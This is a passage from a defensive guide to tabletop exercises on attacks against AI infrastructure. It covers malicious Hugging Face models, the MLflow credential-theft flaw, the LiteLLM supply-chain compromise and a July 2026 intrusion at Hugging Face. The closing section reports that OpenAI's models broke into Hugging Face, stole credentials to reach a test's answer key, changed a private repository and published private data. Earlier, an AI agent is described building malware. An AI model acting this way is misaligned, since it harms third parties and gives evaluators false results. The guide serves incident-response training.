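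It is hard to tell whether anyone still uses the playbook. There is no public sign of a third exercise or a revised edition. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook came out, CISA's page on the exercises still said the agency was going to produce it.

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate cyber defence across critical infrastructure (Egypt Independent, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold the programme, but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. CISA has no visible part in the White House's newer AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concern that the group could struggle to work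 with infrastructure operators without CISA.

So a company replaying the scenario in late 2026 should check the playbook's contacts before the session, since they may be out of date. "Whom in the government would we call, and does that number still work?" is a good extra question to have ready.

### JFrog's fake models

On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported a real case that resembles CISA's second attack. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a tuned version of the language model Llama 3.2, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys.

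JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test triggered the program, which published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second fake model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

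| | CISA's fake release | JFrog's fake models |
|---|---|---|
| What the code steals | Queries and answers | Passwords and access keys |
| When it steals them | For as long as people use the model | As soon as someone loads it with unsafe settings |
| Where they go | A server run by the attacker | The attacker's own repository on Hugging Face |
| Does it work as a chat model? | It has to, or people would stop using it | No |

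These differences change the response. CISA's players have to stop the leak and work out what people typed. A victim of JFrog's fake model would probably notice that it didn't work, delete it and try another, without realising that the damage was already done. The company would then need to replace every password on that machine and find out what the thief had opened with them. On the worksheet, players would trace the attack from the model down to the server, then across to every tool whose password was stored there.

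The destination also matters, because traffic to an unknown server might set off an alert, but a company that downloads models from Hugging Face every day will see nothing odd in a connection to it. In April, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, JFrog, 2026) described an earlier case, in which a malicious JavaScript package stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. ThreatRoundup recommends that servers which load models be able to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. A facilitator could update CISA's script by changing the destination to Hugging Face and seeing whether anyone asks which servers need to upload.

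JFrog's second fake also exposes a gap in NVIDIA's rule about pickle files. The first fake carried its code in two pickle files and in ordinary Python files, and recent versions of PyTorch block the pickles by default. The second had no weights, so a pickle scanner would find nothing, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. If a user has switched on a setting that lets a model's own code run, the Python files run before the computer reads any weights. Converting the model to a safer format would again come too late, so a company that follows NVIDIA's rule would also have to leave that setting off or read the code first.

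The absence of victims shouldn't reassure anyone much. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), which appeared three days after JFrog's report, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. The scan found five malicious models, about one repository in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads between them. "Victims" is too strong a word, because a download doesn't prove that the malware ran. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows at the end of the model file. The attacker later changed the model's chat template, which prepares each prompt, so that the model would print the command to unpack the program, but someone still had to run that command.

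A company that checked the original template and then accepted an update would have missed the change. This resembles CISA's false update, and it suggests that the most realistic part of the 2024 script is when an engineer installs a new version without asking who released it. AI agents are also breaking into systems elsewhere. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs one such case, the July break-in at the company.

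### Worksheet rows for the two attacks

The first two rows cover the spam filter, and the last two cover the fake release. The owners are suggested roles, which a company would replace with names.

| Tool | Location | Lifecycle phase | Attacker techniques | Assessment areas | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open email dataset | Internet: a public collection that the company doesn't control | Data collection | Publish Poisoned Datasets (ATLAS) | Model vulnerabilities | The engineer who chose the dataset |
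| Spam filter | Corporate network: the email system's service account | Model training, model deployment | Poison Training Data (ATLAS); Phishing (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities | The email administrator, with the engineer who fine-tuned the filter |
| Download site for the chat model | Internet: a publisher's account that nobody has verified | Model deployment | AI Supply Chain Compromise (ATLAS) | Technical vulnerabilities | The engineer who approves new versions |
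| Chat server | Development stack: a service account that can send data to the internet | Model deployment, system monitoring | User Execution (ATLAS); Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (ATT&CK), meaning theft through the attacker's own control connection | Technical vulnerabilities, harm and abuse | The infrastructure engineer on call |

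## MLflow, August 2026: an experiment tracker that exposed cloud credentials

In CISA's scenario, the company brings in a poisoned dataset and a fake model from outside. In August 2026, attackers targeted MLflow, a tool that companies run themselves, because they could use it to get credentials for those companies' cloud accounts.

MLflow is an experiment tracker like Slatewell's, and it also stores finished model files and keeps a register of their versions. It is downloaded more than 60 million times a month, according to Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

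MLflow's developers describe the program as having three parts: a tracking server that people open in a browser, a database of runs, and a store for large files such as model weights. Many teams put that store in the cloud. The tracking server then usually has its own cloud credentials, and anyone who can use the server can reach every file those credentials cover.

### Why teams run it without a login

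MLflow starts with a single command, and at first only programs on the same computer can connect to it. To share results, someone has to change a setting so that other computers can connect. This doesn't turn on a login, which, according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, needs extra software, a secret key and another option in the start command. A data scientist in a hurry can easily share the server without taking these steps. The sample command for a team server in MLflow's security guide also leaves the login off, although it does limit which web addresses the server answers to. For production servers, MLflow's developers recommend adding a login through a proxy (a program that stands between visitors and the server) or a VPN.

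A team can also turn off the login by accident if it restarts the server without that option. Even with the login on, a visitor may be able to guess the password, because MLflow creates an administrator account whose default password is in the public documentation, and it doesn't limit the number of guesses.

People do leave such passwords in place. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes a company's requests to language models from different providers. The security company Wiz tried LiteLLM's example administrator key on 3,074 gateways that were open to the internet, and 294 accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). (Attackers had also stolen credentials through LiteLLM's software package in March.) The count covers only exposed gateways, so it doesn't measure how common this mistake is among all LiteLLM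 users or among MLflow users.

MLflow's login has also had flaws. CrowdSec, a security company, describes one that left part of the server open without a password. It saw the first attacks on 20 July 2026 and has since recorded attacks from 129 internet addresses.

When NVIDIA warned in 2023 that MLflow had no login by default, its concern was malicious files that run code when loaded, as pickles can. The August attackers used a different kind of flaw, which the warning didn't mention. But a team that had written "no login" in its worksheet and blocked outside access to the server would have been much safer from both kinds of attack.

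### How an outsider could obtain the credentials

The August flaw is a server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests they choose. Because these requests come from the server, systems that reject outside requests may accept them.

On a rented cloud machine, one of those systems is the metadata service. The cloud provider runs it at an internal address to give programs on the machine temporary credentials, which they need to use the company's storage. This is generally safer than saving a password in a file, where it would be easy to steal. Outsiders can't connect to the service directly, but the protection fails if an outsider can choose where one of those programs sends its requests.

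MLflow's webhooks let strangers choose where the server sent a request. Webhooks are automatic messages to another program, sent, for example, when someone registers a new model. A test feature sends a trial message and displays the reply, and on a default server, anyone who could connect could use it. MLflow checked the original address but followed redirects without checking the new destination. An attacker could redirect the message to the metadata service and read the credentials in the reply.

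MITRE's public record, *MLflow* (2026), lists the flaw as CVE-2026-64849, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An attacker can exploit it without an account or any help from a user. It affects every MLflow version before 3.15.0.

The developers had already tried to block this kind of attack. *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), published in May by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes an earlier request forgery in the same feature, which affected versions before 3.9.0 and required the attacker to log in. Arghire reports that MLflow added a protection in version 3.10.0 that attackers could bypass. A team that had updated in the spring and considered the problem fixed was still vulnerable in August.

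### Attempts and confirmed thefts

The flaw became public on 2 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), and received its official number on 17 August. The security company watchTowr saw attacks within hours. On 19 August, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are already using and gave federal agencies two weeks to fix it.

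The fixed version was available by the time the official record appeared. Many companies wait for that record because their scanners look up flaws by number, so they had only a few hours to act. A team that followed MLflow's own announcements could have had about two weeks.

There is good evidence that attackers tried to steal credentials. watchTowr runs decoy servers that record what intruders do. The company's Yordan Ganchev told Cyber Daily that attackers were using the flaw on cloud-hosted systems "in an attempt to extract credentials and secrets". But decoys aren't any company's real systems, so attacks on them can't show that any company lost anything.

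The evidence of theft is weaker. Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* refers to "several confirmed incidents" in which attackers took credentials, then explored the victims' cloud accounts, mined cryptocurrency or created new accounts so they could return. It attributes the reports to unnamed organisations. The thefts are plausible, since the attack is easy and many companies would keep quiet about it, but nobody can verify them or tell how much was lost. A facilitator should present the attempts as fact and the consequences as part of the exercise's fictional scenario.

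### The same server in three places

The damage an attack can do varies between vulnerable servers, even though they all have the same score of 9.3. Suppose a company runs one unpatched copy of MLflow, with no login, on a cloud machine.

| Where the server runs | Who can reach it | What its credentials open | What an attacker has to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the internet | Anyone | All the company's cloud storage, including customer data and production models | Find the server, which automated scans do constantly |
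| On the corporate network | Every employee, and anyone who takes over an employee's laptop | The same storage | Get into one laptop, for example with a phishing email |
| In an isolated development network, with few permissions | The data scientists who use that network | One bucket of experiment files, which the server can read and add to but not overwrite | Break into the development network |

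Moving the server from the internet to the corporate network keeps most strangers out but leaves the credentials exposed. An intruder who controls only an ordinary office laptop can use this flaw to reach the company's cloud storage, even if the laptop's owner has no permission to open it. Players often overlook this and consider the problem solved once the server is internal.

The third server is safer because privilege tiering gives it a weaker account and firewall rules limit who can connect to it. A company can easily have one protection without the other. If the isolated server kept its powerful account, a malicious package on a colleague's notebook could still use it to reach everything. If the server on the internet had the weak account, strangers would get little from the cloud storage, but they could still read the team's experiments because MLflow would let them in without a password.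 Once credentials have leaked, the firewall may not help, since a thief can often use them from another computer.

It is also easy to map the account's access incorrectly. On Slatewell's whiteboard, a breach of the experiment tracker reaches four other tools, or one if the signature check is in place. That count assumes the tracker's account can write only to the artifact bucket. If an administrator had given it access to all of Slatewell's storage to save time, the tracker would need a second arrow, to the data lake, and the count would rise to six, or three with the check. Agnes drew her arrows from what people told her about the tools, so she would have to look up the account's permissions to find this one.

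Official deadlines now also reflect location. In June, CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws first. Tenable, a security company, says the deadline depends partly on how exposed a system is, and that agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

A company can apply such a rule only if it knows where its servers are. Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that many organisations may not have their MLflow servers in their inventories, or know which ones can be reached from the internet. He was also wary of estimating exposure from download numbers. Automated systems often download a fresh copy each time they run, so one server may account for many downloads.

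### A tabletop opening with three injects

The exercise starts with the stolen credentials already in use, because that is probably when a company would notice. The facilitator reads out:

"It is 9 a.m. on Thursday 20 August 2026. Your cloud provider has sent a warning. At 3:40 this morning, your experiment tracker's account listed every storage bucket in the company. The request came from an address nobody recognises. What do you do first?"

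| Minute | Inject | Who has to act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The night-shift administrator cancelled the account's credentials at 8:15. By 8:40 the stranger was back with new ones | Security staff, then cloud administrators | Cut the tracking server off from the network, cancel the credentials again and look for new accounts |
| 35 | A colleague forwards CISA's notice about MLflow. A scan finds two MLflow servers, one of them missing from the worksheet, and a five-day training run is sending its results to it | Data scientists | Say who started the second server, who uses it and what would happen to the run if it stopped |
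| 55 | Storage records show that the tracker's account replaced a model file on Tuesday night. Yesterday's release included that model | Data scientists and the senior leader | Compare the file with an earlier copy and decide whether to withdraw the release |

The first inject shows players why cancelling the stolen credentials isn't enough. Cancelling them is normally the right move, but here the metadata service will issue new ones to anyone who can still use the flaw. The cloud administrators can't solve this alone, because somebody else runs the leaking program. The facilitator can skip this inject if the players have already isolated the server.

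The second tests who has the authority to decide. Security staff will want to update both servers at once, and the data scientists will point out that stopping the second one could ruin five days of expensive training. Both concerns are valid. A possible compromise is to block outside access to the server, and the server's access to the metadata service, until the run finishes. This works only if the run doesn't need new credentials before then, so the exercise needs a participant who knows whether it will.

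Updating to 3.15.0 fixes the vulnerability but doesn't recover anything already leaked. watchTowr advises companies to patch exposed systems, search their logs for signs of an attack and check whether credentials have leaked. In many companies, different people do these jobs.

The third inject goes beyond the evidence, since none of the published accounts describes an attacker using this flaw to replace a model. It is still worth including if the company's tracker can overwrite production files. Otherwise, an unexplained bill for computing time would be more realistic and closer to what Rescana describes. The cloud administrators would then do most of the work, and the data scientists would have to confirm that none of the computing was theirs.

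One spare question is "If someone restarted the server tonight and forgot to turn the login on, who would notice?"

### Worksheet row for the tracking server

The row describes the most exposed of the three servers. Unsecured Credentials includes theft from a metadata service, and Valid Accounts covers the thief's later use of the stolen credentials. If the storage records show that someone changed a model, the players should add model vulnerabilities.

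| Tool | Location | Lifecycle phase | Attacker techniques | Assessment areas | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow tracking server, older than version 3.15.0, with no login | Development stack: a cloud machine open to the internet, using an account that can read and change all the company's storage | Model training, model evaluation | Exploit Public-Facing Application, Unsecured Credentials, Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | The data scientist who started the server, with the cloud administrator who set its permissions |

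## LiteLLM, March 2026: a software package that spread stolen credentials

The attackers who exploited MLflow had to find each vulnerable server. Five months earlier, a criminal group reached its victims more easily by tampering with a package that the victims' machines then installed.

LiteLLM gives programmers one way to call more than 100 language models. A developer can switch from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic model by changing the model's name and leaving most of the program alone. LiteLLM comes as a library, which programmers build into their own software, and as a gateway for a whole company's requests.

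Either form needs a key for each model provider, and the provider bills whoever owns the key. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, point out that a thief who controls LiteLLM can collect these keys without breaking into any provider. The library also has the same access as the program that uses it. On a data scientist's laptop, that may include cloud passwords and keys for logging in to other machines.

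### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's users

TeamPCP, the group behind the attack, appeared in late 2025. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes a description of the group's method as a cycle. The group plants malware in a tool that programmers use, steals credentials from those who install it, and uses those credentials to plant malware in the tools those programmers make.

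In this case, the cycle included Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Thousands of projects run it automatically, according to Trend Micro. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March 2026.

LiteLLM's developers ran the scanner Trivy in the automated system that tests and releases their software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three features of that system. It didn't pin Trivy to one exact version. All its steps shared an environment, so Trivy could read information meant for the publishing step. That information included permanent passwords for publishing LiteLLM.

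On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, Python's public package index. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, and the main source code on GitHub never contained the malicious code, so a customer who reviewed it would not have found the attack.

Both versions searched the machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.7 did this only when a program loaded the gateway's code. Version 1.82.8 did it whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program, and installing it could be enough to trigger the theft.

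Because of a mistake by the attackers, version 1.82.8 kept launching copies of itself until it overloaded the machine, as FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after it disrupted his computer. Better-tested malware might have stayed on PyPI much longer. Three days later, malicious versions of another package, Telnyx, appeared there too.

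### How long it lasted and how many it reached

Published figures for the attack differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The main ones come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), FutureSearch, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and the security company CloudSEK (2026).

| Source | Time available | Reach | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No count | The developers' own account |
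| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 downloads | Search of PyPI's public download logs between the first upload and 11:25 UTC |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 downloads | The index's own timeline, from upload to quarantine |
| CloudSEK | No separate measurement | More than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines | Reconstruction of who may have been exposed |

PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions is more consistent with a period of 152 minutes than with one of 46. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, installations of all versions combined would total roughly 78,000 in 46 minutes, well below the count for the malicious versions alone. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads is about 46% of the normal number of installations, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40–50%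 of installations simply take the newest version.

That doesn't explain why FutureSearch puts the start of the quarantine so much earlier. A company checking its own machines should use the widest window. LiteLLM's developers advise checking anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. They and PyPI had deleted the packages by then.

CloudSEK's figures need more caution. According to Open Source For You, CloudSEK stresses that they are a reconstruction of exposure, not confirmed compromise. Its 434,000 "software pipelines" are automated systems that build and release software of any kind, and most of them probably have nothing to do with training models. That number is also more than three times the downloads that PyPI counted. One download can serve several pipelines if a company keeps its own copy, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat every pipeline as a victim.

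SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) includes that qualification in the article but not in the headline. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, omits it and describes all 2,500 as affected. SC Media also names NVIDIA among the companies potentially affected, but this isn't evidence that NVIDIA lost anything.

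Two other totals cover the whole TeamPCP campaign, with no separate figure for LiteLLM. *FBI, Australian police arrest two cybercrime suspects* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two men in August over a syndicate that allegedly compromised more than 1,000 organisations. *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) puts the number of stolen credentials at more than 500,000.

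### Mercor and its customers

Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed that it was one of the companies affected through LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen a large amount of Mercor's data, but Mercor's confirmation did not cover that claim. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data.

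The attack could therefore harm an AI developer that never installed LiteLLM. Training data can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model, and a supplier may hold the instructions given to the experts as well as their answers. The developer can't replace the supplier's passwords, but it can close the supplier's accounts on its own systems, ask what the supplier was storing, and decide whether to pause the work. In an exercise, the senior leader makes that last decision, because a pause may delay a model.

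### Later attacks on LiteLLM gateways

In August 2026, Microsoft described a different threat to LiteLLM users in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026). Attackers targeted AI systems exposed to the internet, including LiteLLM gateways. They stole credentials, set up ways to get back in and mined cryptocurrency.

These attackers went directly to gateways that were already running, so a company could be a victim without having installed either of the March versions. It would have to take the gateway off the public internet, fix any flaws and change weak passwords, because removing a bad package wouldn't help. The Hacker News reports that when Wiz tested gateways that accepted the example administrator key, it could also get access to cloud accounts.

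Players can easily confuse the LiteLLM package with the company's own gateway. If someone says "LiteLLM has been hacked", the facilitator can ask which one they mean.

### One tool in four places

Most tools on a worksheet have one location, but LiteLLM can be on the package index, a laptop, a build runner and a production server at the same time. The March attack would have affected each location differently.

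| Location | How the malicious version arrives | What a thief could take | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package index | The attackers upload it with stolen publishing credentials | Nothing of the company's yet | A private collection of reviewed packages |
| Laptop | Someone installs LiteLLM, or another package that needs it | Personal cloud keys and saved passwords | A delay before installing new releases |
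| Build runner | The runner installs the newest version for each build | Passwords for publishing software and models | A pinned version |
| Production gateway | A new release includes the package from the build runner | Keys for every model provider, and database passwords | A release built only from pinned packages |

The question "Are we affected?" may therefore have several correct answers. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, used pinned packages and was safe. A company that ran this image in production could correctly say that its gateway was fine while a data scientist's laptop was sending cloud keys to the attackers. If the worksheet has only one row for LiteLLM, the discussion might end after the first answer, whereas four rows make it more likely that somebody checks the laptop.

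The laptop's owner may not know that LiteLLM is there, because another package can install it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that directly require LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have allowed a malicious version to be installed. The count excludes packages that require it only indirectly. Players should therefore search each machine for LiteLLM, since asking who uses it will miss people who installed it without knowing.

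A lock file, which records the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package, would have protected a build made during the attack. But it wouldn't protect a customer who installs the company's own library, because the customer's computer selects package versions again.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that ignores releases less than, say, three days old. Both March versions were gone before a machine with that setting could have installed them. But a cooldown also delays urgent fixes, such as the one for MLflow in August. PyPI suggests combining it with a scan for known flaws, and some update tools exempt security fixes from the wait. A cooldown also depends on someone finding the malware during the wait, as a researcher did in March after it had run on their machine.

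### The missing row for the scanner

Most teams would probably leave the security scanner off their worksheet. Slatewell's list of twelve tools doesn't include one. When engineers are asked what they use to build models, they tend to name tools that handle data or models, while security staff think of a scanner as part of the defence. It can also be unclear who owns the scanner if the security team chose it but an infrastructure engineer installed it.

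On 23 March, TeamPCP also compromised tools from Checkmarx, which, like Trivy, check software for flaws. Such tools are attractive to attackers because many companies run them automatically on code they are about to release.

A scanner needs to read the software it checks, but not the password used to publish it. LiteLLM's scanner could read such a password only because the scanning and publishing steps shared an environment. The developers have since moved tests, scans and publishing into separate environments, a small example of privilege tiering. A malicious scanner could still give false results, but it could not publish anything as easily.

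The Trivy scanner has an add-on for GitHub's automation service, and users often pin the add-on to a version by its label. Datadog Security Labs found that the attackers had moved 76 of the add-on's 77 labels to malicious code, so a team that had carefully chosen an old version could still have run the malware. PyPI advises teams to pin such tools by fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the code.

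To find similar gaps, the facilitator can ask what else runs during a build. There might be programs that tidy code, report test results or send messages to the team's chat. Each one that can read a password needs a row.

### Why replacing credentials can fail

Stolen credentials keep working after the package is deleted, until someone cancels them. Two failures from 2026 show how easily cancelling them can go wrong.

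The Trivy attack was possible because Aqua didn't cancel all its old credentials at once when it replaced them after an earlier breach, disclosed on 1 March. The replacement "was not atomic", Aqua said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security. It took a few days, during which the attackers could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. CloudSEK summarises what followed as "one unrevoked token, three tools deep", the three being Trivy, LiteLLM's build system and LiteLLM itself.

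The other failure was LiteLLM's own, and it led to a second compromise in October, which Jensen and Wang (2026) describe in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May, a file containing the master key to an internal tool was uploaded to a public GitHub repository. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and identified the key as one to cancel, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token, a kind of digital pass, that gave control of all LiteLLM's repositories.

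The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to release fixes faster, and any two engineers could approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker used one engineer's token to request a release and the other's to approve it.

FutureSearch argued in March that the attack would have been prevented by Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces permanent passwords with short-lived ones tied to a project's release system. That is probably true of the March attack, in which the attackers uploaded the packages directly. LiteLLM then adopted the feature. LiteLLM acknowledges that in October the attacker took over the release system, which automatically built, signed and published the malicious version. Customers who checked only the signature would have accepted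 it.

The October thieves also worked quickly. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and that within about four and a half hours of the upload someone was testing which AI models they could use with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from that release by 26 October. Still, a company that plans to replace its credentials by the end of the week will probably be too late.

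### A tabletop question about recovery

The facilitator can skip the discovery of the malware and begin with its consequences:

"This morning a laptop, the build runner and the production gateway all installed LiteLLM 1.82.8. You have disconnected the laptop and the runner, but the gateway is still serving customers. Which credentials must you replace, in what order, and who holds the list?"

The players should write down their answers separately before discussing them. If their lists differ, the company has no reliable list, and the safest course is the one LiteLLM took in October, when it set out to cancel every token on every internal system and supplier's platform, including many the attacker may never have seen.

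Datadog Security Labs recommends beginning with credentials that can publish code, reach the build system, read shared secrets or create cloud infrastructure. For this company, the order might be:

| Order | Credentials | What a thief could do with them | Who replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts that publish software or models | Pass malware on to customers | Release engineer |
| 2 | Accounts for the build system and the store of shared passwords | Read the new passwords as they arrive | Infrastructure engineer |
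| 3 | Cloud accounts that can create machines or users | Create another way in | Cloud administrator |
| 4 | Keys for model providers | Run models at the company's expense | Gateway's owner |
| 5 | Database passwords and login keys for single machines | Read or change what is on them | Each system's owner |

The order can change. A database of patients' records should move up, and so should the provider keys if they have no spending limit. In October, the attacker inside LiteLLM's systems was mainly looking for keys to AI models. Different people can also work on different rows at once.

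Players should treat cancelling a credential and issuing a new one as separate steps. The release engineer can cancel the publishing accounts immediately, since the company can manage without a release for an afternoon, but shouldn't put new credentials on the build runner until someone has rebuilt it. The gateway is harder to handle because cancelling its provider keys will interrupt the service and, as with the MLflow server, a thief may collect the new keys. The senior leader has to choose between an outage now and more theft, unless the engineers can quickly start a clean gateway elsewhere.

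The list should give each credential's name, what it opens, who can cancel it and what will stop working if it's cancelled. It shouldn't contain the credentials themselves. Someone also needs to keep a copy outside the systems the company may have to shut down.

Three injects would test the plan, all based on real events:

- **A manager looks for confirmation online.** The public discussion of the attack has been closed, and hundreds of bots are filling it with messages. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded this on the day. The players have to decide whether to continue without word from LiteLLM's developers.
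- **The only person who can cancel an account is asleep.** In October, PyPI froze the malicious release at 13:23 UTC, but the container images stayed up for another 57 minutes while LiteLLM woke the people with access to them.
- **Two months later, an old key still works.** The task list marks it as "identified for replacement". The players should say who was supposed to check, and how.

An evidence column like Slatewell's would prevent the last one if it required evidence that someone had tried the old key and the system had rejected it.

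### Worksheet rows for LiteLLM and the scanner

The rows describe a company that uses LiteLLM in all four places and runs a scanner on its build runner.

| Tool | Location | Lifecycle phase | Attacker techniques | Assessment areas | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security scanner, not pinned | Development stack: the build runner, where it can read the release account's password | Model deployment | Supply Chain Compromise, Unsecured Credentials (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | The infrastructure engineer who runs the builds, with the security engineer who chose the scanner |
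| LiteLLM package | Internet: PyPI, under an account that belongs to LiteLLM's developers | Model evaluation, model deployment | AI Supply Chain Compromise (ATLAS) | Technical vulnerabilities | The engineer who approves outside packages |
| LiteLLM on a laptop | Corporate network: a data scientist's own account, with saved cloud keys | Model evaluation | Unsecured Credentials, Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | The data scientist who uses the laptop |
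| LiteLLM on the build runner | Development stack: the release account, which can publish software and models | Model deployment | Supply Chain Compromise, Unsecured Credentials, Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities | The infrastructure engineer who runs the builds |
| LiteLLM gateway | Development stack: a production server, using a service account and the keys for every model provider | Model deployment, system monitoring | Unsecured Credentials, Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | The engineer on call for the gateway, who also keeps the list of its credentials |

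## Hugging Face, July 2026: an intrusion through dataset processing

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and took credentials, which they used to look for the answers to a test of how well they could break into software. The people who tampered with LiteLLM, by contrast, were after the credentials themselves.

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know whose models were responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. Each company had records of about half the incident, and for several days neither knew about the other half.

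### From an uploaded dataset to several clusters

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, which processes the files on its own machines, called workers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in this step and ran code on a worker. The intruder then took cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

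A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which separates the two weaknesses. The first was a file disclosure that exposed the worker's own files, including credentials. Only the second, a template injection, let the intruder run code, by making a program treat an outsider's text as instructions.

Many datasets come with settings or scripts that control how a program loads them, and the security company Rapid7 warns that such material often behaves like executable code. NVIDIA's rule about pickle files wouldn't have helped, because nobody had to load a model. Hugging Face's own workers opened the dataset, so the attack didn't need a careless customer, unlike the malicious model files that JFrog reported in November.

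Slatewell's whiteboard shows how bad labels from the vendor could reach the training cluster. An attacker could also use bad files to take over the machines that read them. So a facilitator should ask which machines open files from outsiders, and which credentials an intruder could find on them.

The intruder did much of the damage at Hugging Face through one shared account. A setup mistake had given the account administrator rights on several clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The intruder also needed flaws in the code to get in, so noze's conclusion that the weak point was accounts, not code, is only partly right. Privilege tiering might still have confined the break-in to one cluster.

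OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the intruder went from running code on one worker to having administrator access to several clusters in under 13 hours, overnight from Saturday to Sunday.

### What the intruder reached and who noticed

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions that the intruder took from 9 to 13 July. According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 of them (28%) took place on the first two days, before the intruder had entered Hugging Face's production systems, so the total is higher than the number of actions inside the company. Another 7,677 took place on Saturday 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds.

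Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company credits the system with finding the intrusion, but the alerts didn't get the priority they needed. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system connected the signals but didn't alert the staff on call. According to noze, nobody connected the signals while the attack was under way.

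Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, but found no access to other customer content. The datasets appeared to hold challenges and solutions for OpenAI's test and a related one. The intruder also read records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published software was clean.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach cautions that even if no tampered package was released, the intruder may have been able to change one. OpenAI's technical report supports this caution by describing how agents changed a private source-code repository at Hugging Face and proposed adding the change to the main code, although it never reached a release. Agents also copied some private data into public datasets. In an exercise, the note-taker should therefore list what the players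 have checked separately from what they only assume is safe.

### The test at OpenAI

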